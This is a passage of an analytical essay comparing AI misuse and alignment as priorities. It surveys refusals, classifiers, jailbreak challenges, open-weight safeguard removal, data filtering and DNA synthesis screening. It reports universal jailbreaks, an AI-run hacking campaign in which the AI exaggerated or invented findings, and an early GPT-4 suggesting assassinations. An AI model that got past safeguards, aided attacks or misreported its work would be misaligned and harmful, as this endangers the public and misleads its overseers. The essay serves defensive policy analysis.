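This assumes that alignment is certainly solvable, which many people doubt. If it is solvable with probability *s*, misuse leads whenever *q* is more than 0.30 times *s*. If each problem has a 50% chance of being solvable, misuse is again ahead by 3.3 to 1. Anyone who rejects misuse as hopeless therefore has to show that it is much less likely to be solvable than alignment.

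Cotton-Barratt includes the same kind of probability in his estimates. For fusion, he assumed annual spending of $5 billion, an annual benefit of $1,000 billion from a working reactor, and a 50 per cent chance of success by the time total spending reached a hundred times the amount spent so far. On these assumptions, each extra dollar would bring about $22 of benefit. The probability for a perpetual motion machine is close to zero, so work on one has almost no value, however neglected it is.

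In these terms, the lack of a known solution is encouraging if it reflects a small *R* and discouraging if it reflects a low *q*. 80,000 Hours warns that neglect is a good sign only when people neglect a problem for bad reasons. Ageing contributes to almost two thirds of the world's ill health, yet few institutes study how to prevent it, partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard. By contrast, if most people ignore a problem because its victims haven't been born yet, their neglect is no evidence that the problem is hard.

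Nielsen's case for external alignment contains both kinds of reason. His argument about markets would explain the neglect without implying that society's defences can't work, so misuse looks like a good choice for a funder. But he also fears a recipe for ruin, which would be very hard to defend against, and that makes misuse look like a poor choice.

These reasons can also interact in a way that doesn't show up in the averages. Suppose there is an even chance that a cheap recipe for ruin exists. If it does, misuse carries 9 points of risk and no defence is possible. If it doesn't, misuse carries 1 point and is soluble. The average risk is then 5 points and *q* is 0.5, comfortably above the threshold of 0.30. But work on misuse can help only in the world where there is 1 point to remove, so the soluble risk averages half a point, and alignment leads by 3 to 1. Anyone who thinks misuse is most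 dangerous where defence is impossible should multiply risk by solubility in each possible world before taking the average.

Past failures are evidence about *q*, but its strength depends on what people tried. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Wu (2026) models someone who can spend resources to come up with new approaches. Each approach is either sound or flawed, and the problem is either easy or hard, but the person knows neither. When an approach fails, it may be flawed or the problem may be hard.

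Wu shows that the best policy is to switch between new approaches and old ones. If a second approach also fails, the problem is more likely to be hard, which makes the first failure weaker evidence against the first approach, so that approach is worth trying again. In one of Wu's examples, a person works on the first approach for 1.06 units of time and on the second for the same amount, then divides their effort between the two for another 0.13 units before looking for a third. If they knew how hard the problem was, they would never go back to an approach they had abandoned.

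They never stop looking for new approaches, even after many failures, if "hard" means only that a problem takes longer to solve, but they give up after a limited number of approaches if it means the problem is impossible.

A simplified version of the model shows why the number of different approaches tried matters. Suppose a problem has a 50 per cent chance of being solvable and, if it is, each approach has a one in four chance of working when people pursue it far enough. After one approach has failed completely, the chance that the problem is solvable falls only to 43 per cent, however much work went into that approach. After ten different approaches have failed completely, it falls to 5 per cent. A total such as *R* doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

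By this test, the evidence that misuse can't be solved is weak. Most proposals against insider misuse are untried, so they haven't failed, and several defences against outsider misuse partly work.

The answer also depends on how ambitious a solution has to be. Stopping every person from misusing AI is probably impossible, but it may be possible to make one kind of attack much harder. 80,000 Hours cautions that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to look more promising than broad ones. A fair comparison would set a narrow goal for misuse against a similarly narrow goal for alignment, not against aligning any future superintelligence.

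### Partial solutions and double counting

So far the example has assumed that people solve each problem all at once. If alignment has partial solutions, some of its risk is already gone. Suppose they have cut that risk from 10 points to 4. The next unit of alignment work then has less risk to remove, and misuse comes first as long as *q* is greater than 0.12.

This calculation applies the old chance of success, 0.00022 per unit, to what is left of the problem. Cotton-Barratt's *The law of logarithmic returns* offers some support for this. He argues that when a field contains many separate problems, its total progress tends to grow with the logarithm of the resources put in, so each doubling of resources achieves about as much as the last. One of his examples is that the United States has approved new drugs at a roughly steady rate even though spending on them has grown exponentially, though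 he admits there may be other reasons for this.

The law is least reliable for young fields, and work on both AI problems is young. Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the total number of contributors. In mature fields the relationship was logarithmic, but in new ones the number of first-rate contributors grew with the square root of the total. It is unclear how well such counts measure progress. If progress on both AI problems grew with the square root of resources, an extra unit of resources would be about three times as productive on a problem that had a tenth of the resources, instead of ten times. In the original example, before any partial solutions, the lead for misuse would shrink from 3.3 to about 1.6.

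Partial solutions can affect the estimate in more than one place, so they are easy to count twice. *The Important/Neglected/Tractable framework needs to be applied with care* (Wiblin, 2016) describes how this happens with neglect. A neglected problem scores high on neglectedness, on importance because the problem is still serious when nobody has dealt with it, and on tractability because nobody has yet taken the best opportunities. Almost the whole case for the problem then rests on one observation. Wiblin suggests rating each factor while holding the others fixed, for example by asking how tractable a problem is compared with others that are equally neglected. A commenter objected that this splits a single estimate into three and recombines them, losing information at each step.

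The corresponding mistake with alignment is to reduce both its importance and its tractability because people have already solved most of it. In the example, 4 of the original 10 points remain. A funder can multiply the remaining 4 points by the share of them that the next unit will remove, or the original 10 points by the share of the 10 that it will remove. Someone who uses the 4 points and also cuts tractability to 40 per cent, because only 40 per cent of the problem is left, counts the same progress twice. The threshold for *q* would then fall to about 0.05, and misuse would look like the better choice even if it were almost certainly insoluble.

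However, partial solutions can legitimately affect tractability if they provide new information. They may show that alignment research works better than anyone expected. If that made the next unit of work three times as likely to succeed as the log-uniform model implies, the threshold for *q* would rise from 0.12 to 0.36, slightly above its value before accounting for partial solutions. Or past progress may have used up the easy work, in which case the next unit would achieve less. The existence of partial solutions doesn't settle which is true. Comparing how much risk recent and earlier work removed per unit would be more informative.

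The same adjustment has to apply to misuse. If existing safeguards have cut the risk from misuse from 5 points to 2, while the risk from misalignment has fallen from 10 to 4, the misuse risk is again half as large and the threshold returns to 0.30. People who subtract the benefits of alignment methods but not those of safeguards will overstate the case for putting misuse first.

### When only a complete solution protects

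Some partial solutions may not reduce the risk at all. A determined attacker who finds nine of ten routes closed will use the tenth. Similarly, if MIRI is right that the first critical attempt at superintelligence has to succeed, an alignment method that is nearly good enough may save nobody.

Funders are usually advised to put each dollar where it does the most good at the time, and to switch when something else becomes better. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *concave and convex altruism*, explains that this works when each extra dollar achieves less than the one before, but can fail when the early dollars achieve little and the later ones a great deal. A funder who follows the rule may then keep choosing small immediate gains and never reach the larger benefit. When returns increase in this way, it is often better to choose one project and fund it fully.

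A threshold alone doesn't overturn the worked example, because Cotton-Barratt's model already assumes that only a full solution has any value. When nobody knows where the threshold is, each unit of effort has some small chance of being the last one needed, and effort still tends to help more on the more neglected problem. That result changes when people learn roughly where the threshold is.

Suppose that incomplete alignment methods remove none of the 10 points of risk, but researchers conclude from them that a full solution will take at most 2,000 units of work in total, rather than 100,000. If 1,000 units have already been done, the chance that the next unit completes the solution rises from 0.00022 to 0.00144, and its expected benefit rises to 0.0144 points. That is twice the expected benefit of a unit of work on misuse, even if misuse certainly has a solution. Partial progress therefore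 lowers the priority of alignment if it has already removed most of the risk, but raises it if the risk remains and a full solution is close.

It is hard to tell when a problem is nearly solved, though. Cotton-Barratt points out that when people divide a research question into smaller ones, a single part may contain almost all the difficulty, so researchers could solve nine parts out of ten and still have nearly all the work ahead of them. MIRI would probably say this of alignment, since it thinks the remaining work could take generations. A funder who wants to pay for the last step therefore needs evidence about how hard the remaining parts are.

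Thresholds can also weaken the case for a neglected problem when work on it is just beginning. saulius (2020) used to think it an advantage that almost nobody was working on certain animal welfare issues, such as the use of fish as bait, but explains in *A cause can be too neglected* why it is also a disadvantage. The first people in a field have to build its knowledge from nothing and may have to found an organisation in which everyone is a beginner. Some work against misuse could face similar difficulties. If it needs 1,000 units of routine preparation before any defence can operate, the 101st unit cannot complete the job. It may still be worth doing, but only if others will do the rest.

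This makes a funder's decision depend on what other funders do. Someone who can pay for 50 units of a 1,000-unit gap achieves nothing alone, but may achieve a great deal per dollar if enough others contribute. The Forum essay suggests conditional pledges, in which funders commit their money but get it back if the project doesn't reach its target. Without an agreement like this, funders who split their money equally between misuse and alignment to be fair to both could end up with two unfinished defences that protect no one.

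## Technical safeguards against misuse

In the worked example, whether misuse ranked above or below alignment depended partly on how much of the risk from misuse existing safeguards had already removed. Nobody knows how much that is, but researchers have measured how hard it is to get past particular safeguards. Their results are directly relevant to the claim that misuse by outsiders has no technical solution.

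### Trained refusals

Developers usually train models to refuse harmful requests through feedback methods such as RLHF, but these trained refusals are weak on their own. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested an Anthropic model against attempts to extract information about chemical weapons. With no safeguard beyond its training, the model refused only 14 per cent of them.

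A new model can also fail to refuse requests that earlier models refused. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an example from OpenAI's flagship model of November 2026. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological threats, asked an early version with its outer filters switched off for help with evading biosecurity screening. The model rarely refused, although earlier OpenAI models had refused under the same conditions. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. Versions with all their safeguards switched on had refused throughout, so the filters would have made up for the missing refusals.

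As a partial solution, refusal training is therefore fragile. It deters casual misuse but needs other layers around it.

### Filters on requests and replies

One such layer is a classifier, a second AI system that reads users' requests and the main model's replies and blocks any that look dangerous. Sharma and colleagues first wrote rules in ordinary language. Their rules on chemical weapons, for instance, allow explanations of household chemicals but forbid help with acquiring or purifying restricted ones. A language model then generated examples of permitted and forbidden conversations, and the researchers trained classifiers on them. One classifier checks the request, and another scores the reply as the main model writes it and can stop it partway through. When a new danger appears, developers can change the rules and generate new examples.

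Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version, offering up to $15,000 for answers to ten forbidden questions. The researchers were mainly worried about universal jailbreaks, single approaches that reliably get past the safeguards on most questions in a field, because a novice would need dependable help with many steps. After more than 3,000 hours, nobody had found a universal jailbreak. One report looked like a success, but a fault in the surrounding software had let some text through after the classifier flagged it.

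That early version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. An improved version refused over 95 per cent of attempted jailbreaks in automated tests, but it raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and needed about 24 per cent more computing. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a week-long public jailbreaking challenge. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the model, and one of the four winning teams found a universal jailbreak, a single approach that passed all eight levels.

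*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's next system, which reads each reply together with the request that prompted it. A first check reuses the main model's internal activity, so it needs very little extra computing, and it passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a stronger classifier. The system adds 3.5 per cent as much computing as the previous generation did. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, it flagged one in 2,000 queries. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one serious breach, which took 30 hours to discover. No approach drew answers to all eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

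The evidence that the new system is cheaper to run is stronger than the evidence that it is harder to breach. Attackers found one serious breach in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the previous generation. At the earlier rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 breaches on average, and if breaches occurred at random, there would be about a 12 per cent chance of seeing one or none. The new system is probably stronger, but one breach is too few to show by how much. Bounty hunters also may not be the best attackers. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

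Some ways of getting past a filter also make the model less capable, so even a successful attacker may get worse answers. Two attacks lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74 per cent, one to 49 per cent and the other to 32 per cent. But the gap between these results suggests that attackers could find other methods that do less damage.

All these results come from Anthropic's tests of its own products. The best independent evidence is in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of testing by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, and the jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. But for two leading systems released six months apart, the expert time needed to obtain answers about biological misuse rose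 from 10 minutes to over 7 hours. AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

This progress is uneven. Some recent systems are still vulnerable to basic jailbreaks that anyone can find, and even well-defended ones are often much weaker outside biology. AISI found almost no correlation between a model's ability and its resistance to attack, and concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort developers put into them. This suggests that some of the remaining weakness exists because companies aren't using available methods.

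Classifiers are clearly a partial solution. They may come close to a known solution for one narrow risk: a novice working alone who wants a well-defended commercial model to explain how to make a biological weapon. But the hours of expert effort measure only how hard a jailbreak is to discover. Once somebody has found one, they can share it with people who could not have found it themselves, and it will work until the developer notices and fixes the weakness.

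### Account checks and monitoring

Besides using classifiers to screen conversations, a developer can look at who a user is and what they have done before, then ban the account or give a vetted user more access. A vetted virologist could then get answers that the public version doesn't give, which makes it easier to keep the public version strict.

False alarms limit what developers can do with these signals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service receives 100 million queries a day and that 100 of them come from people trying to make weapons. A filter that stops 0.05 per cent of queries will stop 50,000, and even if those include all 100 dangerous ones, 99.8 per cent will be harmless. Refusing to answer the harmless queries is a small inconvenience, but reporting every sender to the police would be intolerable. Looking at an account's behaviour over weeks can narrow the search, but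 it reduces users' privacy.

The suspected Chinese campaign with Claude Code that Bengio mentioned shows that monitoring can detect misuse, but sometimes late. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that the group, which it calls GTG-1002, had attacked about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. By its own estimate, the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and people stepped in at a few important decisions, though the AI also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. Anthropic says it detected the activity in mid-September, then banned the accounts and warned the victims over the following days.

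Detection after the first break-ins helped in this case because spies want to stay inside a network and the victims could still remove them. It would help much less against someone who needed only one set of instructions. Determined groups can also use stolen or false identities.

Account checks are hard to evaluate. Developers can count the accounts they ban but not the attackers they miss, and they can't learn how many real attackers succeed by having testers pose as customers. Account checks probably reduce risk, but to count as a partial solution they must do so measurably, and there is much less evidence of that than there is for classifiers.

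### Why open-weight models are the hardest case

Once a model's weights are public, people can run it without the developer's filters and account checks, and the developer can't fix weaknesses in copies they already have. The only remaining safeguards are those built into the model, and users can remove them with further training.

An open model's refusals are easy to remove. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports on tests by Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, which scored more than 130 models from 0 to 100 on how consistently they refused to help with attacks. Open and closed models did about equally well before anyone modified them. One of Meta's open models, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 97, but a version without its refusals scored about 3. Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models, held more than 29,000 entries that advertised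 models as uncensored or free of safeguards. The test did not measure whether a person could have used the models' answers. Apart from one extremist chatbot, Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups had used the models.

More capable models have the same weakness. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra says that her team found it trivial and inexpensive to remove the safeguards from several open models about as capable as the leading closed ones.

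Some open models also refuse less to begin with. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers a Chinese model that was probably the most capable open-weight model when it appeared in June 2026. GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious hacking requests, but none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it to turn software flaws into working attacks without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models CAISI tested. CAISI and AISI later jointly tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model. According to The Decoder, it outperformed GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking tasks but was well behind the leading American models, and its safeguards didn't block any of the tasks.

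Trained refusals are barely a partial solution for a capable open-weight model. They stop people who don't bother to remove them, but they hardly hinder determined adversaries.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

A safeguard might still work after a model is published if the model never learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch. They used a list of keywords to find documents about potentially dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two of the keywords, about 8 per cent of those in the main stage of training. A gentler version used a small classifier in the final stage of training to restore documents it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the total computing, and the filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated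 tests.

The researchers then tried to train the missing knowledge into the filtered models. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text related to biological threats. Safeguards that developers add after the main training had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

This result counts against Nielsen's near-certainty that further training would undo the precautions in Evo 2, but it only partly answers him. Evo 2 learned from genomes rather than text, and a determined group could train for longer. O'Brien and colleagues had trained each model on 550 billion tokens, and the 300 million tokens of further training were only about 0.05 per cent of that. Their models were also small, with 6.9 billion parameters, and the tests measured harmless knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. A much larger model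 might be able to work out some of the missing facts from the rest of biology.

A model that hasn't memorised dangerous facts can still use them if someone supplies them, such as through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that a further technique, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, helped with this problem, but none of the defences they tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the missing information.

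Filtering is also better suited to biology than to hacking. A model can be an excellent programmer without knowing any virology, but it would be hard to train one to fix security flaws without it knowing how they work.

Developers can instead try to make a finished model resist retraining. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented a method that withstood the attacks its developers tried, which they took as evidence that the problem was tractable. O'Brien and colleagues report that the method struggled against retraining in later tests by others and damaged unrelated abilities. Guerra says it is unclear whether tamper-resistant safeguards will ever be achievable. Tamper-resistant training remains mainly a research aim. Filtering has the better claim to be a partial solution, because it made retraining more than ten times harder in a controlled experiment.

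A developer can avoid relying on safeguards by publishing only models that would not be very dangerous without them. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that this version was less capable than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" threshold for biological risk. Shah and colleagues describe a similar safety case, in which a developer argues that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If the tests are good enough, this approach is a known solution for that release. But the tests don't establish that the next, more capable model is safe, and they don't prevent a rival from publishing without testing.

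### What a lag can buy

Open models are usually some months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the gap had averaged four months since January 2026 on an index combining many tests. That was about the difference in ability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the gap was four months on short tests of particular hacking skills and up to seven months on simulated attacks against whole networks. The table adds the gaps implied by CAISI's comparisons and two other estimates from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

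| Published | Source | Abilities compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | General | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Hacking | About 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

These figures don't make clear whether the gap is closing. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025, so on its tests the gap had narrowed by July 2026. Epoch AI's later estimate is at the upper end of AISI's range, but the two organisations use different tests. AISI also warns that its result doesn't predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen.

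The lag gives defenders time to prepare, which AISI calls an "adaptation buffer". While only closed models have a new ability, their developers can restrict who uses it, and governments can test the models to find out what to prepare for. Companies can use the same models to find and repair flaws in their software before attackers get an equivalent model without safeguards. This works only if the closed models are well guarded and defenders act quickly.

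Attackers can also use a security fix to find the flaw it repairs. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Defenders of software like this have to get fixes to users as well as write them.

Open models help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of SaferAI, considers this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang, for example, can change its tactics in a week, before a hospital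 can update its defences.

Six months may be enough for a large software company to repair its most important products, but it is very little time for a hospital to replace old equipment or for a country to prepare for an engineered disease. A lag is therefore a partial, temporary solution, and it is most valuable where defenders already know what to do and can do it quickly.

### How much models help attackers

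How strong a safeguard needs to be depends on how much an attacker would gain by getting past it. The GTG-1002 case shows that models can already do much of the work in a hacking campaign. The evidence about biological weapons is more ambiguous.

The largest public experiment is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to learn tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants received goals and a stocked laboratory, but had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves. The core steps were growing cells, assembling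 DNA and producing a harmless virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The models probably helped a little. People with access to them got further at almost every intermediate step, and 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.6.

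So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If the models had doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the increase. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Their participants were novices, many of whom used the models poorly, and the models dated from mid-2025. A real attacker, however, would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the trial didn't require.

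AISI found a much larger effect on written plans. Non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan for recovering a virus in the laboratory, compared with those who had only the internet. The two results are compatible, because writing a good plan doesn't require steady hands or the ability to recognise unhealthy cells. In the laboratory trial, the models' mistakes were a problem for novices, as was their own lack of practical skill. SecureBio and RAND later analysed the novices' conversations with the models and, according to Homeland Security News Wire, found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, so the trial is weak evidence about how much they could help an attacker.

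Developers have acted without waiting for firmer evidence. O'Brien and colleagues quote three warnings from 2025:

- Anthropic introduced stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make or use weapons of mass destruction.
- OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as having high biological and chemical capability, as a precaution.
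- Google DeepMind said that versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro due within months might reach its threshold for helping novices cause harm.

Companies use these thresholds to decide when to add safeguards, so crossing one does not prove that a model would help someone build a weapon. Claude Opus 4 was among the models in the laboratory trial, where AI made little difference to who finished. Adding safeguards was still reasonable, because a company that waits for proof might not act until after an attack. By November 2026, SecureBio had judged GPT-6.2 Astra highly capable in biology, but found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct leap.

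Guerra stresses that getting information from a model is only one small step towards a biological attack. The attacker would still have to obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. Safeguards on models therefore don't have to stop everyone if the later steps have strong barriers. Her team recommends such barriers, including checks on orders for synthetic DNA, early detection of misuse, and the ability to respond quickly and trace an attack to its source.

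## Laws, access rules and social defences against misuse

Checks on DNA orders and similar barriers have an advantage over filters and refusals because they work the same way whichever AI model an attacker has used. If these barriers were good enough, misuse would have a known solution even though attackers can sometimes defeat the safeguards on models. Governments already use several such barriers against outsiders, but insiders are harder to stop because they may control the barriers.

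### The bad principal problem

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023), a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sets out ways to keep powerful AI away from people who would misuse it. It starts from the "bad principal problem", where the principal is whoever the system is aligned with. If the principal wants to do harm, better alignment makes the harm easier, because it makes the system more useful to them and reduces their risk of an accident while using it.

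A chatbot's customers aren't usually its principal in this sense, because the developer has trained it to put the developer's wishes first. An early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not yet harmless, shows what happens without that training. When a tester pretended to be a radical who wanted to slow down AI, it suggested assassinating leading people in the field and named some of them. Nobody suggests that OpenAI meant to release that version.

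Outsiders who obtain a model's weights can make themselves its principal, since retraining a model to remove its safeguards is cheap. Guest and colleagues therefore think guarding existing models is more important than stopping malicious people from training their own. They recommend better security at AI companies and suggest considering limits on publishing the weights of the most powerful models. The public could still use these models through websites and other services that the developer controls. To stop malicious people from training models, governments could license developers and control access to the largest computing clusters. The paper also briefly recommends punishing misuse and "hardening" society against it, for example by using AI to repair software before criminals can attack it.

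The limits on access have weaknesses that were less obvious in 2023. Training a leading model then cost tens of millions of dollars, which kept most malicious groups out without any law. But the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls as chips and methods improve, so controls on computing power only delay such groups. A country's limits on publishing weights don't bind developers elsewhere, and Chinese open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so these limits mostly delay misuse too.

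Punishment depends on detection. Barak (2026), in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, imagines a North Korean intelligence officer considering using an American model for an illicit project. The officer may as well try if the worst that can happen is a refusal, but the attempt looks much less attractive if it might expose the whole plan and perhaps get the officer killed. Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI who writes in a personal capacity, concludes that monitoring can protect where refusals alone would not. It should work best on spies and criminals, who have something to lose, and less well on Nielsen's cultist, who expects to die with everyone else and so has little reason to fear prison.

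### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Someone who wants to build a virus from its published genetic sequence needs the DNA itself, which companies sell to order. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes how a company can screen these orders. The company compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks whether the customer is suspicious, and then fills, delays or rejects the order. If someone copies the published code for a smallpox protein into an order form, the comparison should catch it.

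Comparing DNA sequences with a list of dangerous ones works less well on new designs. An AI tool might produce a sequence that is as dangerous as a listed one but doesn't resemble it, so a good screener has to consider what a sequence does. A US federal standard was due to move from screening for resemblance to screening for function on 13 October 2026. Eleven days before that date, the government had still not issued the guidance companies needed to apply the standard, according to *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026).

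*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces American rules on nucleic acid screening from voluntary guidance in 2010 to a requirement for recipients of federal research money, which a new executive order revoked in 2025. While the replacement was overdue, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking for screening to be required by law. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) notes that leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA signed it too. Industries rarely ask to be regulated, but responsible companies have had to compete with others that skip the checks.

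The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains its main terms, which come into full force in October 2027:

- Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers.
- To qualify, suppliers must screen orders of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
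- Benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA inside a laboratory, must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.
- NIST will test screeners and suppliers by trying to get past them, where earlier rules let companies vouch for themselves.
- Violators can lose their funding at once and remain ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole institution.

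These checks are much stronger than the voluntary ones, but they apply to the people least likely to plan an attack. The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a cult is unlikely to have a federal research grant. Suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may screen everyone, though they don't have to. Those that sell only to private customers have little reason to pay for screening. A future administration could also revise the policy, and NIST's part in it depends on funding.

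Congress could close much of this gap. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have proposed a bill on screening, and there is another in the House of Representatives. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that a universal rule would help responsible companies, since those that refused to comply would lose access to the world's largest market for synthetic DNA. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign companies may also adopt screening to keep American customers, even without an international agreement. But companies that don't need American customers would not have this incentive. China has about 34 per cent of the world's DNA suppliers, and ChinaTalk argues that the United States should bring up screening in its talks with China on AI.

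Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds and organises work on biological security, describes its targets for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). It wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants to prevent attackers from finding out which suppliers might let an order through.

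That secrecy matters a great deal. Suppose 80 per cent of suppliers screen orders and 90 per cent of those that screen would recognise a dangerous one. An attacker who chooses a supplier at random then has a 28 per cent chance of success. One who needs three dangerous orders, each from a randomly chosen supplier, has about a 2 per cent chance of getting all three without a refusal. But an attacker who knows of one supplier that doesn't screen will succeed every time.

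Researchers can now assemble genomes from short fragments of DNA, so Monrad and colleagues consider it insufficient to screen only gene-length orders. They also warn that many current screening procedures may become inadequate because of AI agents unless developers update them. Their plan depends on securing benchtop machines, but as far as they can tell nobody works on this full-time. They are optimistic about solving these problems, but accept that screening may one day become less reliable than they had hoped, in which case they would give it lower priority. They are already looking at other points where an attacker needs help or materials, including contract laboratories, automated laboratories and suppliers of live pathogens.

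Screening is at best a partial solution, and there is no good estimate of how many attacks it would prevent. Its largest gap is legal, because the American government has designed checks for buyers who spend federal money but hasn't applied them to anyone else. The claim that nobody knows how to prevent misuse is therefore wrong in this case, since a known measure could be used more widely.

### Repairing software and preparing for pandemics

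Screening is meant to stop attackers from getting materials. Other defences reduce the harm from an attack once it has begun, or remove the weaknesses it would exploit.

Barak gives three reasons why so much software is insecure. Developers earn more from new features than from security, and other people often suffer the harm when criminals exploit a flaw. Organisations such as hospitals and city halls often can't afford staff to install every update and set up their systems correctly. And people fall for tricks, such as a web address with one letter changed. The typesetting program TeX shows that complex software can be nearly free of bugs if its maker has different priorities. Donald Knuth, who wrote it, stopped adding features in 1990 and has only corrected errors since.

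Barak expects AI to weaken the first two causes. If writing code costs almost nothing, a company no longer has to choose between features and repairs. AI could eventually help prove mathematically that important programs do what they should. A small charity could use AI agents to install updates and watch its network day and night. He concludes that AI will probably help defenders more than attackers, though attackers may adopt it sooner.

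The evidence so far fits that short-term warning better than the hopeful conclusion. GLM-5.3 used published Firefox repairs to produce attacks before users had received the repairs, so cheaper repairs didn't help those users in time. Barak's long-term case also depends on who deploys the defensive agents, and he thinks companies and governments should do more to help small organisations. He suggests that if many organisations relied on the same AI for security, they could partly protect themselves by updating that one system. But they would also share its weaknesses, so attackers who learned to deceive it could get into all of them.

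The damage from biological attacks is harder to repair, but the attacks are also harder to carry out, because the attacker must still complete physical steps after getting a model's advice. Barak recommends early detection of new viruses, faster vaccines and better protective equipment, which would be useful even if nobody ever attacked, because they would help in natural pandemics. Like DNA screening, these measures would also work against a misaligned AI system.

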